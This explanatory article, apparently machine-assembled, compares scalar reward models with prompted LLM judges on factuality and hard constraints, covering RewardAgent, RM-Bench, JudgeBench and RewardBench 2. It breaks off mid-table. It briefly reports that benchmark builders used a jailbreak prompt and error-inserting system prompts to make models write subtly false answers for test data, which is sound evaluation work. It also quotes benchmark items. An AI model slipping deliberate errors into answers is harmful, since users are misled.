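# Scalar reward models and prompted LLM judges: how well each selects factual answers and enforces hard constraints

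## How trained reward models and prompted judges score a response

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates the quality of a language model's response to a prompt, usually with a number. It lets developers rate millions of responses without paying people to read them all. Reward models spread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against that reward model. Many developers now prompt a general language model to act as the judge instead of fitting a reward model.

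A small example shows what a scorer has to catch. Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases and wants the answer in at most 20 words. The answer must be true and it must fit the limit. Here are three candidates:

- Answer A: "As the Moon orbits Earth, we see a changing share of its sunlit half." (True, 14 words.)
- Answer B: "Earth's shadow covers a different part of the Moon each night." (False, since this confuses phases with a lunar eclipse; 11 words.)
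- Answer C: "The Sun lights half of the Moon, and as the Moon travels around Earth each month, the share of that lit half visible from here grows and then shrinks." (True, but 29 words.)

### What the score is for

The simplest use of a score is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates N responses to a prompt, the scorer rates each one, and the user gets the response with the highest rating. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) writes the ratings as a list of rewards R = [r₁, r₂, …, r_N], from which the system picks the index of the largest. If a scorer gives response A 1.5, B 0.5 and C 1.0, the user receives A.

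Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change the weights of the language model being trained, called the policy. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model limits how far the policy changes. Algorithms differ mainly in how they convert scores into weight updates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The three scores above have a mean of 1.0, so before the division A gets +0.5, B gets −0.5 and C gets zero. The policy learns to produce A more often and B less often, but C's score gives it no training signal, even though C broke the user's limit.

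Best-of-N only needs the scorer to put the right response first, so mistakes in ordering the others do no harm. GRPO uses every score in the group, which is why Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *IF-RewardBench* that judges should be tested on ranking many responses, not just on picking a single winner.

### Building a scalar reward model

A scalar reward model is a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. It is trained on preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the preference labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both. Scalar reward models can therefore depend on prompted judges. One of the datasets that Malik and colleagues used to train reward models contains 270,000 comparisons, all labelled by GPT-4o,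 and a scalar model trained on such data learns to imitate a prompted judge. Human annotators often disagree with each other, and *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) puts their agreement in early RLHF papers at 65 to 75 percent.

The network starts as an ordinary pretrained language model, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers called the hidden state at each position. Normally a final layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with a linear layer that has one output, the score. *Reward Auditor* (2025) gives the formula as R(x, y) = W · h, where x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state at the last token and W the weights of the new layer. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, W is a list of 4,096 numbers, compared with billions of weights in the rest of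 the network. The model also computes outputs at earlier positions, but the standard method discards them. Any information about the response that affects the score must therefore be in the last hidden state, which the network computes in a single pass through the text.

Nobody tells the network what number to output. The training signal comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives each item i a hidden strength p(i) greater than zero, and sets the probability that i beats j at

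P(i beats j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so the usual move is to write p(i) = exp(r(i)) and let the network supply r. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(i)) then gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic or sigmoid function, written σ, applied to the difference r(i) − r(j). The loss for one training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

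loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

For the pair in which an annotator chose A over B, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give strengths of exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48 and exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65. The probability that A wins is then 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the model scored both answers equally, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset.

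Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference between them at 1, so the probability stays at 0.73 and the loss at 0.31. Because the loss depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, the model could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing its loss. This doesn't affect best-of-N, since the same response still scores highest, or GRPO, which subtracts the mean. But it means the scores have no fixed zero point. A 1.5 on the Moon question can't be compared with a 3.0 on a question about tax law, and no particular score separates true from false or 20 words from 21. Best-of-N will still select the highest-scoring candidate when all of them are wrong.

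How strongly each pair affects training also depends on the difference in scores. The slope of the loss has magnitude 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.27 when A leads by 1 and 0.02 when A leads by 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as hard-example mining, with the largest gradients on pairs whose scores lie close together. That is true of pairs already in the correct order, but pairs in the wrong order have even larger gradients, such as 0.73 when B leads by 1.

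A preference label carries one bit of information and omits the reason for the preference. An annotator who prefers A to C may have counted the words or may like crisp answers. The network learns whatever features of the text predict the labels across the dataset, and these need not be the ones anyone intended. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list a preference for longer responses among the known spurious biases of reward models, and this bias works against enforcing a 20-word limit. The label also omits how much better the chosen response was. Meta restored that information in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin inside the loss, larger where annotators had expressed a stronger preference, but Lambert recounts that the Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing gains from it. The trained model outputs a number with no explanation, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based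 LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists first among the limitations of this design.

### Building a prompted judge

A prompted judge is a general language model that needs no preference pairs or new layer. Its prompt contains instructions on how to judge, the user's question and one or more responses. The model writes an assessment and then a verdict in a fixed format, which a few lines of code extract from the text.

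Lambert reprints the best-known prompt of this kind, from the chat evaluation MT-Bench. The judge must compare two responses impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must begin with a short explanation and end with a letter for the better response, or a third letter for a tie. It must also avoid position bias, which means favouring a response because of the order in which it appears, and must not let length influence its decision.

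This last warning is sensible for open-ended chat, where judges tend to reward padding, but it causes a problem on the Moon question. The judging prompt in *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists five criteria in order: safety, accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness and helpfulness. The judge must immediately reject an unsafe, inaccurate or off-topic response, and must disregard response length. Under these rules, B loses to A on accuracy. A and C are both safe, accurate and relevant, so comprehensiveness decides between them, and C has slightly more in it. A judge that applied the prompt literally would therefore choose C, even though it broke the word limit. Changing the prompt to fix this takes a minute, whereas a scalar model with the same flaw needs new training data.

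Judging prompts come in three main formats.

| Format | What the judge receives | What it returns | Possible results for the Moon answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise score | The question and one response | A number on a stated scale | A: 9, B: 3, C: 7, out of 10 |
| Pairwise comparison | The question and two responses | The better response, or a tie | A over B, A over C, C over B |
| Checklist | The question, one response and a list of requirements | Met or unmet for each requirement | A: 2 of 2, B: 1 of 2, C: 1 of 2 |

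A pointwise judge, like a scalar reward model, scores each response without reference to the others. But judges use a coarse scale and often give several responses the same rating. Malik and colleagues asked judges for whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, and also tried a variant of the pairwise format in which the judge sees all four responses at once and picks the best.

A pairwise comparison gives a verdict on two responses rather than a score for each, so ranking a larger set requires combining many verdicts. Wen and colleagues compare every possible pair and convert the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. The number of judgments grows much faster than the number of responses, and eight responses already make 28 pairs.

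With a checklist, a person or another language model first lists the separate requirements in the instruction, and the judge then marks each as met (1) or unmet (0). Wen and colleagues define the response's score as the average of these marks, r = (1/n) Σ j(k), where n is the number of requirements and j(k) is the mark for requirement k. If the two requirements are "is true" and "has at most 20 words", A scores 1.0 while B and C both score 0.5, so the average does not distinguish a false answer from one that is too long. Most readers would prefer C, but that preference depends on how much each requirement matters, which the checklist does not record. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by recording a preference only when one response does at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one. This rule ranks A above both B and C but does not rank B against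 C.

### Models trained to write judgments

A trained generative reward model writes text like a prompted judge but learns from preference data like a scalar model. Developers fine-tune a language model to write an assessment and then give a score or verdict. Much of the literature divides these three types into only two groups. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), for example, sorts reward models into discriminative ones, which output only numbers, and generative ones. Lambert's chapter covers generative reward modelling and the prompted judge under one heading. But a model trained on tens of thousands of labelled comparisons can behave quite differently from a general chatbot with a good prompt, and researchers who group them together cannot separate the effect of writing an assessment from the effect of training.

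The usual training method is also reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy. The model reads a question and two responses, writes a critique and names a winner, and it earns a reward if the winner matches the label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that with only two possible verdicts, a model can be right half the time without sound reasoning, and training then reinforces the bad critique along with the lucky guess. They compared critiques from several models with critiques written by people. For RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a trained generative model, 44 percent of judgments paired a correct verdict with a flawed critique. The figure was 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both prompted judges. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the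 comparing, and they checked its reliability on only 49 examples. Still, a written critique is weaker evidence of how a model reached its verdict than it appears to be.

Some generative models give a verdict without writing a judgment. As *GRAM* (2025) describes it, the model receives the question and both responses, then predicts a single token naming the better one. The probabilities of the two possible tokens serve as a score. In CAMEL, the absolute value of the log of their ratio measures how confident the model is. The log-ratio is a difference between two log-probabilities, much like the difference between two rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. However, the generative model sees both responses when it decides, while a scalar model scores each one alone. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, train one network to give a one-token verdict first and then write a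 judgment if that verdict looks uncertain.

LMUnit is harder to classify as a trained reward model or a prompted judge. It takes a question, a response and one explicit criterion, which its developers call a unit test. It can write a rationale before it produces a score token from 0 to 6. The final score is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 4 a probability of 0.5, 5 a probability of 0.3 and 6 a probability of 0.2, the response gets 4.7. Training combines a loss for reproducing example rationales and scores, a squared-error loss on the score, and the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the weighted scores of two responses.

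Saad-Falcon and colleagues present LMUnit as a combination of generative judges and classifier-based reward models, and benchmarks classify it differently. Malik and colleagues label it a judge, together with Gemini and Claude. Wen and colleagues list it among the dedicated discriminative reward models, next to scalar models such as Skywork-Reward-V2. It fits best among the trained generative reward models, because it was fine-tuned to write a rationale and then a score. Wen and colleagues considered dedicated reward models suitable only for rating a response as a whole, so they left LMUnit out of their checklist test, although it was built to score one criterion at a time.

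### Truth, hard constraints and soft constraints

A response is factual if its claims are true or, when the user has supplied documents, if those documents support them. Factual errors can be small. In a RewardBench 2 example about the two main forms of cricket, one rejected answer is a plausible overview that includes a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six.

A hard constraint is an instruction whose fulfilment anyone can check objectively. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives the examples of JSON format, three bullet points and exactly 100 words. RewardBench 2 includes more unusual ones, such as an answer without the letter u. A soft constraint, such as a particular emotional tone, needs interpretation. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) defines hard constraints as those that deterministic rules or code can verify, and in practice the boundary depends on which checks people have coded.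 *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) counts only length, format and keyword requirements as hard, and uses a language model to check everything else.

Most scorers of either kind run without tools such as web search or code execution, so they have only the input text and their weights. Answer B's sentence about Earth's shadow is false, but nothing in the question or the sentence itself reveals this. The scorer can reject it only if its weights already encode something about the causes of lunar phases, and for an obscure fact they may not. A judge can write out its own explanation and compare the answer with it, which gives it more steps of computation than a scalar model's single pass, but that explanation comes from the same weights and can contain the same mistake. For scalar models, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes a further risk that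 fitting a new output layer for a new task can distort what the network learned in pretraining, which includes factual knowledge. When documents are supplied, the evidence is in the input, and the scorer has to match claims against it.

Rejecting Answer C for breaking the word limit requires no knowledge of the world, only counting to 29. Language models are poorly suited to this because they receive text as tokens, which do not line up neatly with words. The letters inside a token are not separately present in the input either, so even an instruction to avoid the letter u is awkward to check. A scalar model must count within one pass, and its only training signal about counts is what the preference labels imply. A judge can number the words one by one in its assessment if the prompt or its training leads it to. Peng and colleagues found language models particularly weak at verifying length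 and keyword constraints, and suspect a general difficulty with counting.

An ordinary program can check constraints like these exactly. Peng and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write the checking code for each length, format and keyword requirement in their training data, and they found almost no errors when they read the code themselves. No such program can check Answer B's claim about Earth's shadow. Checking it against outside sources would require a search, and a model would still have to read the results and decide whether they contradict the claim.

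## The 2025 Tsinghua test of scalar models, prompted judges and tool-based checks

In February 2025, Peng, Qi and colleagues at Tsinghua University published *Agentic Reward Modeling*, which reported an early experiment comparing six scalar reward models with six prompted judges on factuality and explicit constraints. They also built their own scorer, RewardAgent, which supplements a scalar model's score with a fact check and generated Python code. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the scores don't show which model is best to use now.

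Every test item was a question with two responses, one better than the other, so random guessing would be right half the time. The team ran the existing models through the toolkit from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced that benchmark. The highest-scoring open model at the time was ArmoRM, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, at 89.0. The best open chat model used as a judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored 75.4. These results suggested that a small scalar model was the better choice, but RewardBench mixed chat, safety, code and mathematics, and had no separate score for factuality or for constraints.

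### The three test sets

Older benchmarks often took the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a scorer could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by having GPT-4o write both. For the chat part of the benchmark, GPT-4o answered factual questions, and a jailbreak prompt then made it insert errors into its answers. Human annotators verified both the correct answers and the inserted errors. Each answer exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In "normal" comparisons the two answers share a style. In "hard" comparisons the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and in "easy" ones the right answer does. The paper reports 183 chat pairs in its text but 129 in one of its tables, and the Tsinghua percentages are consistent with 129.

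*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Tan and colleagues sampled several answers per question from GPT-4o and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The Tsinghua team used the knowledge part, which has 154 response pairs for questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options each. An answer key determines which response is right, so the labels don't depend on personal preference.

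Peng and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for constraints, so they built one, IFBench. The Allen Institute for AI later gave the same name to an unrelated benchmark, which tests how well language models follow constraints. Peng and colleagues took 500 short instructions from a public chat dataset, had GPT-4o add three to five constraints to each, and dropped the contradictory instructions, leaving 444. GPT-4o then wrote eight responses per instruction. In each pair, the chosen response satisfies every constraint, while the rejected one violates three or more in the 47 simple pairs, two in the 133 normal pairs and one in the 264 hard pairs.

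IFBench tests content and style requirements as well as hard constraints. Peng and colleagues describe the labelling only as automated verification, so it is unclear how they checked a requirement such as a humorous tone. The test sets are not fully independent of RewardAgent, because its developers made IFBench and three of them had worked on RM-Bench.

### What the scalar models and judges got right

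The percentages below cover the experiment's main models. RewardAgent appears in two versions, one built on GPT-4o mini and one on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Scorer | RM-Bench chat, normal | RM-Bench chat, hard | JudgeBench knowledge | IFBench simple | IFBench normal | IFBench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scalar models** | | | | | | |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 72.3 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
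| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 78.0 | 31.8 | 57.8 | 78.7 | 69.2 | 59.8 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 74.4 | 26.1 | 61.7 | 74.5 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 82.7 | 35.1 | 55.8 | 87.2 | 68.4 | 56.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 77.5 | 25.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 | 69.2 | 53.8 |
| **Prompted judges** | | | | | | |
| Llama3 Instruct, 8B | 9.3 | 20.2 | 2.6 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 70.2 | 59.4 | 51.9 |
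| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 27.9 | 64.6 | 85.1 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| o3-mini | 76.0 | 38.6 | 66.6 | 81.9 | 76.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 64.0 |
| **RewardAgent** | | | | | | |
| Open models | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 70.2 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 78.7 | 69.2 | 78.0 |

On the hardest IFBench pairs, the 8B Skywork model scored 59.8 percent, ahead of GPT-4o at 54.4 and behind o3-mini at 64.6. With 264 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about six points, which is too wide to rank the three with confidence, and GPT-4o's result is consistent with guessing. Among the judges, the best were o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The 70B scalar model scored six points below the 8B one.

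Style had a much larger effect. The accuracy of INF-ORM, the 70B model, fell from 77.5 percent on normal RM-Bench comparisons to 25.1 percent on hard ones, so it picked the wrong answer about three times in four when that answer was longer or better formatted. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the scalar model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false sentence's score to 4.66.

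Most of the prompted judges had the same weakness. GPT-4o dropped from 71.4 percent on the normal comparisons to 27.9 percent on the hard ones, and GPT-4o mini from 60.5 to 15.0. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 83.7 to 50.1, about chance. An 8B Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had the highest hard score among the judges, 56.8 percent, but it got only 42.1 percent of the normal comparisons right, so it was not a good judge of facts.

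Much of the bias in scalar models seems to come from their training data. Liu and colleagues tested four 13B scalar models from the same series, each trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different source. On hard chat comparisons, the model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data scored 52.8 percent, while the one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, scored 12.6 percent. The model trained on Anthropic's data was only slightly better at spotting errors when the styles matched (59.7 against 54.3 percent), but it gained far less on easy comparisons, where style favoured the right answer (61.2 against 87.6 percent). So a scalar model need not be this sensitive to style, and Skywork's next generation did far better on RM-Bench.

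### Why the JudgeBench scores depend on the scoring rule

On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1, a strong prompted judge, scored 74.4 percent, and the best scalar model, InternLM2-20B, scored 61.7 percent. However, Tan and colleagues tested several of the same models on the same questions and found the opposite order.

| Scorer | Peng and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
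| InternLM2-7B (scalar) | 56.2 | 56.5 |
| InternLM2-20B (scalar) | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64.6 | 50.6 |
| o3-mini (medium effort for Tan and colleagues) | 66.6 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.4 | 59.1 |

The InternLM2 scores barely changed, so the questions were probably the same and the difference lies in how each team handled the judges. Tan and colleagues showed the judge every pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped. Swapping the order cannot affect a scalar model's scores, but if the judge changed its verdict, or called a tie both times, they marked the pair wrong. Under this rule, a judge that always chose the first response would score zero, and one that chose at random each time would score 25 percent.

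The Tsinghua scoring was evidently more lenient. GPT-4o's 64.6 percent of 154 pairs comes to 99.5 pairs, so some pairs earned half a point. The prompts also differed, as Tan and colleagues had the judge write its own answer before comparing the responses. The fairer scoring rule depends on the use. A system that shows the judge each pair once, in random order, gets something close to the lenient score, but the strict score is more relevant to a developer who needs verdicts that stay the same when the order changes.

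GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage on both JudgeBench and IFBench because it had written the responses. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt JudgeBench with responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's accuracy as a judge across all subjects fell from 64.3 to 44.8 percent. They also found that models judged pairs correctly about as often as they answered the questions correctly. GPT-4o solved 48.7 percent of the knowledge questions and judged 50.6 percent of the pairs correctly. This is consistent with a judge being limited by its own knowledge when it has no outside evidence.

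### Llama3-8B's score of 2.6 percent

Llama3-8B Instruct got only 4 of the 154 JudgeBench pairs right. If it had preferred the wrong answer in the other 150, reversing its verdicts would give 97.4 percent accuracy, far above DeepSeek-R1. An 8B model is not that accurate, so the score must reflect a fault in the procedure. Ties don't explain the low score, because a judge that always called a tie would score near 50 percent if ties earned half a point.

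Peng and colleagues offer no explanation in their paper or its appendix. The most likely explanation is that the model seldom wrote its verdict in the format the evaluation script required, and that the script counted unreadable verdicts as wrong. The effect would be the same if the model nearly always preferred the first response and the right answer always came second.

Other results suggest that small Llama models can judge at least somewhat better than this. When the Tsinghua team added Llama3-8B's direct scores to ArmoRM's, the combination got 55.5 percent on JudgeBench, slightly more than ArmoRM alone. Tan and colleagues measured 38.3 percent for the newer Llama-3.1-8B under their stricter rule. The 2.6 percent is therefore no evidence of how much small judges know, though it shows why it is useful to check how many verdicts a script could read.

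### How RewardAgent works

RewardAgent starts with a router, a language model that selects which checks to run for each instruction. Its prompt lists a constraint check, for requirements such as length, keywords or format, and a factuality check, for instructions whose answers may contain factual claims. An instruction can trigger one, both or neither.

The factuality check works on two responses at once. Earlier methods such as FActScore split a response into individual claims and verify each one, which takes many searches. RewardAgent checks only what the responses disagree about, in four steps:

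1. The model names one key contradiction between the two responses, or returns an empty list if it finds none.
2. It writes a search query that could settle the contradiction.
3. It gathers evidence, either by answering the query from its own knowledge or by sending it to Google.
4. It reads the evidence and both responses and gives each response a factuality score.

Answers A and B to the Moon question disagree about whether phases come from the changing view of the sunlit half or from Earth's shadow. A query about the cause of lunar phases should settle it. Checking only contradictions saves work, but it misses any false claim that both answers make.

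To check hard constraints, the model first lists those in the instruction, then writes a Python function for each one that takes a response and returns true or false. An interpreter runs the code, and if the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. The final score is the share of constraints that the response satisfies. On the Moon question, a single line of code that counts the words would pass A and B and fail C.

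The last component adds everything up:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here r_RM is ArmoRM's score for response y to instruction x, each aᵢ is the result of one check, and λ and the wᵢ are weights, which the team set to 1. Suppose ArmoRM's scores for Moon answers A, B and C are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A passes both checks and totals 3.5. B and C each fail one check and total 1.5 and 2.0, so C ranks above B because of its higher ArmoRM score.

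The effect of setting every weight to 1 depends on the reward model, because scalar reward models have no common scale. In the Schrödinger example the false answer led by 0.18, which one factuality point would easily reverse, but that point would hardly matter with a base model whose scores typically differ by ten. Peng and colleagues say that other reward models could replace ArmoRM, but the weights would probably need to change too. The factuality score also runs from 0 to 1 in the paper's description but from 1 to 10 in the prompt. If the raw 1-to-10 scores went into the sum, a factual difference could outweigh every constraint in the instruction.

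### Which parts made the difference

The GPT-4o mini version scored highest on both parts of RM-Bench and on the hard IFBench pairs. The version with open models scored 67.8 percent on those hard pairs, higher than every scalar model and prompted judge. Both versions trailed GPT-4o and the 27B Skywork model on simple IFBench pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 on JudgeBench.

To see where the gains came from, the team replaced each check with a score from the same model, which they prompted once. They also ran an "oracle" version, which skipped the router and always used the check that suited the test set.

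| Version | RM-Bench (mini) | JudgeBench (mini) | IFBench (mini) | RM-Bench (open) | JudgeBench (open) | IFBench (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RewardAgent | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 | 66.4 | 52.9 | 66.9 |
| Factuality check replaced | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 65.8 |
| Constraint check replaced | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| Both replaced | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 44.8 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
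| Oracle | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 68.5 |

With GPT-4o mini, each check helped on the benchmarks it was meant for. Replacing the factuality check lowered scores by 19 points on RM-Bench and 15 on JudgeBench, and replacing the constraint check lowered the IFBench score by 15 points. The language model was the same in every row, so the improvement came from the procedure. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, and it especially supports using generated code for hard constraints. GPT-4o mini could write useful checks for hard IFBench pairs even though it did little better than chance when it judged them directly.

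On JudgeBench, the open version of the full system scored 52.9 percent, lower than with both checks replaced. Its oracle version reached 73.1 percent, which suggests that the Llama3-8B router often failed to call the factuality check. *ARM-Thinker*, a later reward model for images and documents, was instead trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to call tools. The 73.1 percent score is surprising because it puts an 8B model with no outside evidence level with DeepSeek-R1 and slightly above GPT-4o mini running the same procedure. It would need replication before anyone relied on it.

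Using Google search lowered the average score slightly, from 72.5 to 70.3 percent for the GPT-4o mini version and from 63.2 to 62.5 for the open one. On JudgeBench, the GPT-4o mini version fell from 68.2 to 60.7. Peng and colleagues suspect that the search results contained noise or irrelevant text, but they did not analyse the failures. The GPT-4o mini version also fell from 78.7 to 68.1 percent on simple IFBench pairs and rose from 69.2 to 80.5 on normal ones, although a search engine should have little effect on checks of word limits and formats. Swings this large make it risky to draw conclusions from gaps of a few points anywhere in these tables.

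### Choosing among 32 answers and training on the scores

The team also tried RewardAgent in best-of-N selection. Llama3-8B Instruct and GPT-4o each generated 32 responses per prompt, and either ArmoRM or the GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent picked one. The prompts came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and from IFEval and CELLO, two tests of instruction following. RewardAgent picked better responses than ArmoRM for both models, and the oracle version did better still. The paper reports these results only in graphs, without exact figures.

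Training used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Zephyr, the 7B model being trained, wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 instructions. For each instruction, the response the scorer rated highest became the better one in the pair, and the response it rated lowest became the worse one.

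| Training data | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| Pairs picked by ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| Pairs picked by RewardAgent (open models) | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 |

Training on ArmoRM's choices improved instruction following but lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by three points. Training on RewardAgent's choices avoided that loss and produced larger gains on the other three tests. RewardAgent's advantage was less consistent when the responses came from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of answers from several models. Its labels then gave better results than ArmoRM's on TriviaQA and IFEval but slightly worse ones on TruthfulQA and CELLO. Peng and colleagues write that RewardAgent's labels consistently beat UltraFeedback's original GPT-4 labels, but in their own results the GPT-4 labels did better on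 two of seven tests, CELLO and the chat evaluation MT-Bench.

### Whether fewer parameters made it cheaper

Peng and colleagues call RewardAgent more cost-efficient because the open version beat larger reward models and GPT-4o overall without extra training data or more parameters. The overall score somewhat favours RewardAgent because half of it comes from RM-Bench chat, given that the published averages match a formula that counts normal and hard RM-Bench comparisons as separate tests. More importantly, the team did not measure how much money or time the system uses, and parameter count is a poor guide to the cost of a system that calls its models repeatedly.

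Their prompts show how many calls RewardAgent makes. For one pair of responses that needs both checks, it makes one call to the router, four for the factuality check when that check relies on the model's own knowledge, one to list the constraints, and one per constraint to write the code. With three hard constraints, that is nine calls, plus any repairs to faulty code, and ArmoRM must also score both responses. A scalar model on its own needs two passes, and a pairwise judge needs one call.

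The open version uses three models, ArmoRM, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with about 23 billion parameters in total. If every call handled the same amount of text, the nine calls and ArmoRM's scoring would take about as much computation as a 76B model reading that text once. That saves no computation compared with the 70B scalar model, and most of the calls also write text, which is slower than reading it. The claim is more plausible against GPT-4o, since nine calls to small models may well take less computation than one call to a large one.

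The amount of computation also depends on how many responses are being scored. RewardAgent writes its constraint code once per instruction and can run it on 32 responses with almost no extra computation. The factuality check compares responses in pairs. A knockout tournament among 32 responses would take 31 comparisons and 124 model calls, and comparing every pair would take 496 comparisons and 1,984 calls. Peng and colleagues do not say which scheme they used for their best-of-32 experiment.

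## RewardBench 2: picking the best of four answers

The Tsinghua tests compared answers two at a time, whereas best-of-N selection picks one answer from a larger group. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is closer to that task. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. A scorer gets full credit only if it ranks the correct one first, so random guessing averages 25 percent.

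RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70 percent are unpublished questions that people typed into chatbots, and the team checked all of them for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Factual accuracy and hard constraints have separate domains, and the correct response is determined very differently in each.

### Where the right answers come from

The Factuality domain has 475 prompts. Nine language models, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the responses. Some wrote normally, and others wrote under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that told them to slip in subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones. The team grouped one accurate response with three inaccurate ones and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four was most accurate. They dropped the roughly 30 percent of prompts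 on which it disagreed with GPT-4o and spot-checked examples from the rest.

The Precise Instruction Following domain (Precise IF) has only 160 prompts. Malik and colleagues added one constraint to each question, taken from the Allen Institute's IFBench (not Tsinghua's benchmark of the same name), and code checks whether each response satisfies it. In one example, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" and wants every sentence of the answer to end with an emoji. All four responses trace the word to the Greek "politikos", but three of them leave some sentences without an emoji.

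All four responses to a Precise IF prompt come from the same model, so that they are similar in quality apart from whether they meet the constraint. RewardBench 2 also leaves out constraints that tended to ruin the answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The domain therefore tests whether a scorer detects a violation, but not how it weighs one against other faults. It would not include a choice like the one in the Moon question between B, which is short and false, and C, which is true and too long. A scorer that ignored the constraint and judged only general quality should score near 25 percent.

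### Scores on facts and on constraints

The table gives percentages for nine of the models, ordered by Factuality score. The benchmark's developers trained the two Llama-3.1 scalar models.

| Scorer | Type | Factuality | Precise IF | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5-72B | Trained generative | 87.2 | 54.4 | 90.1 |
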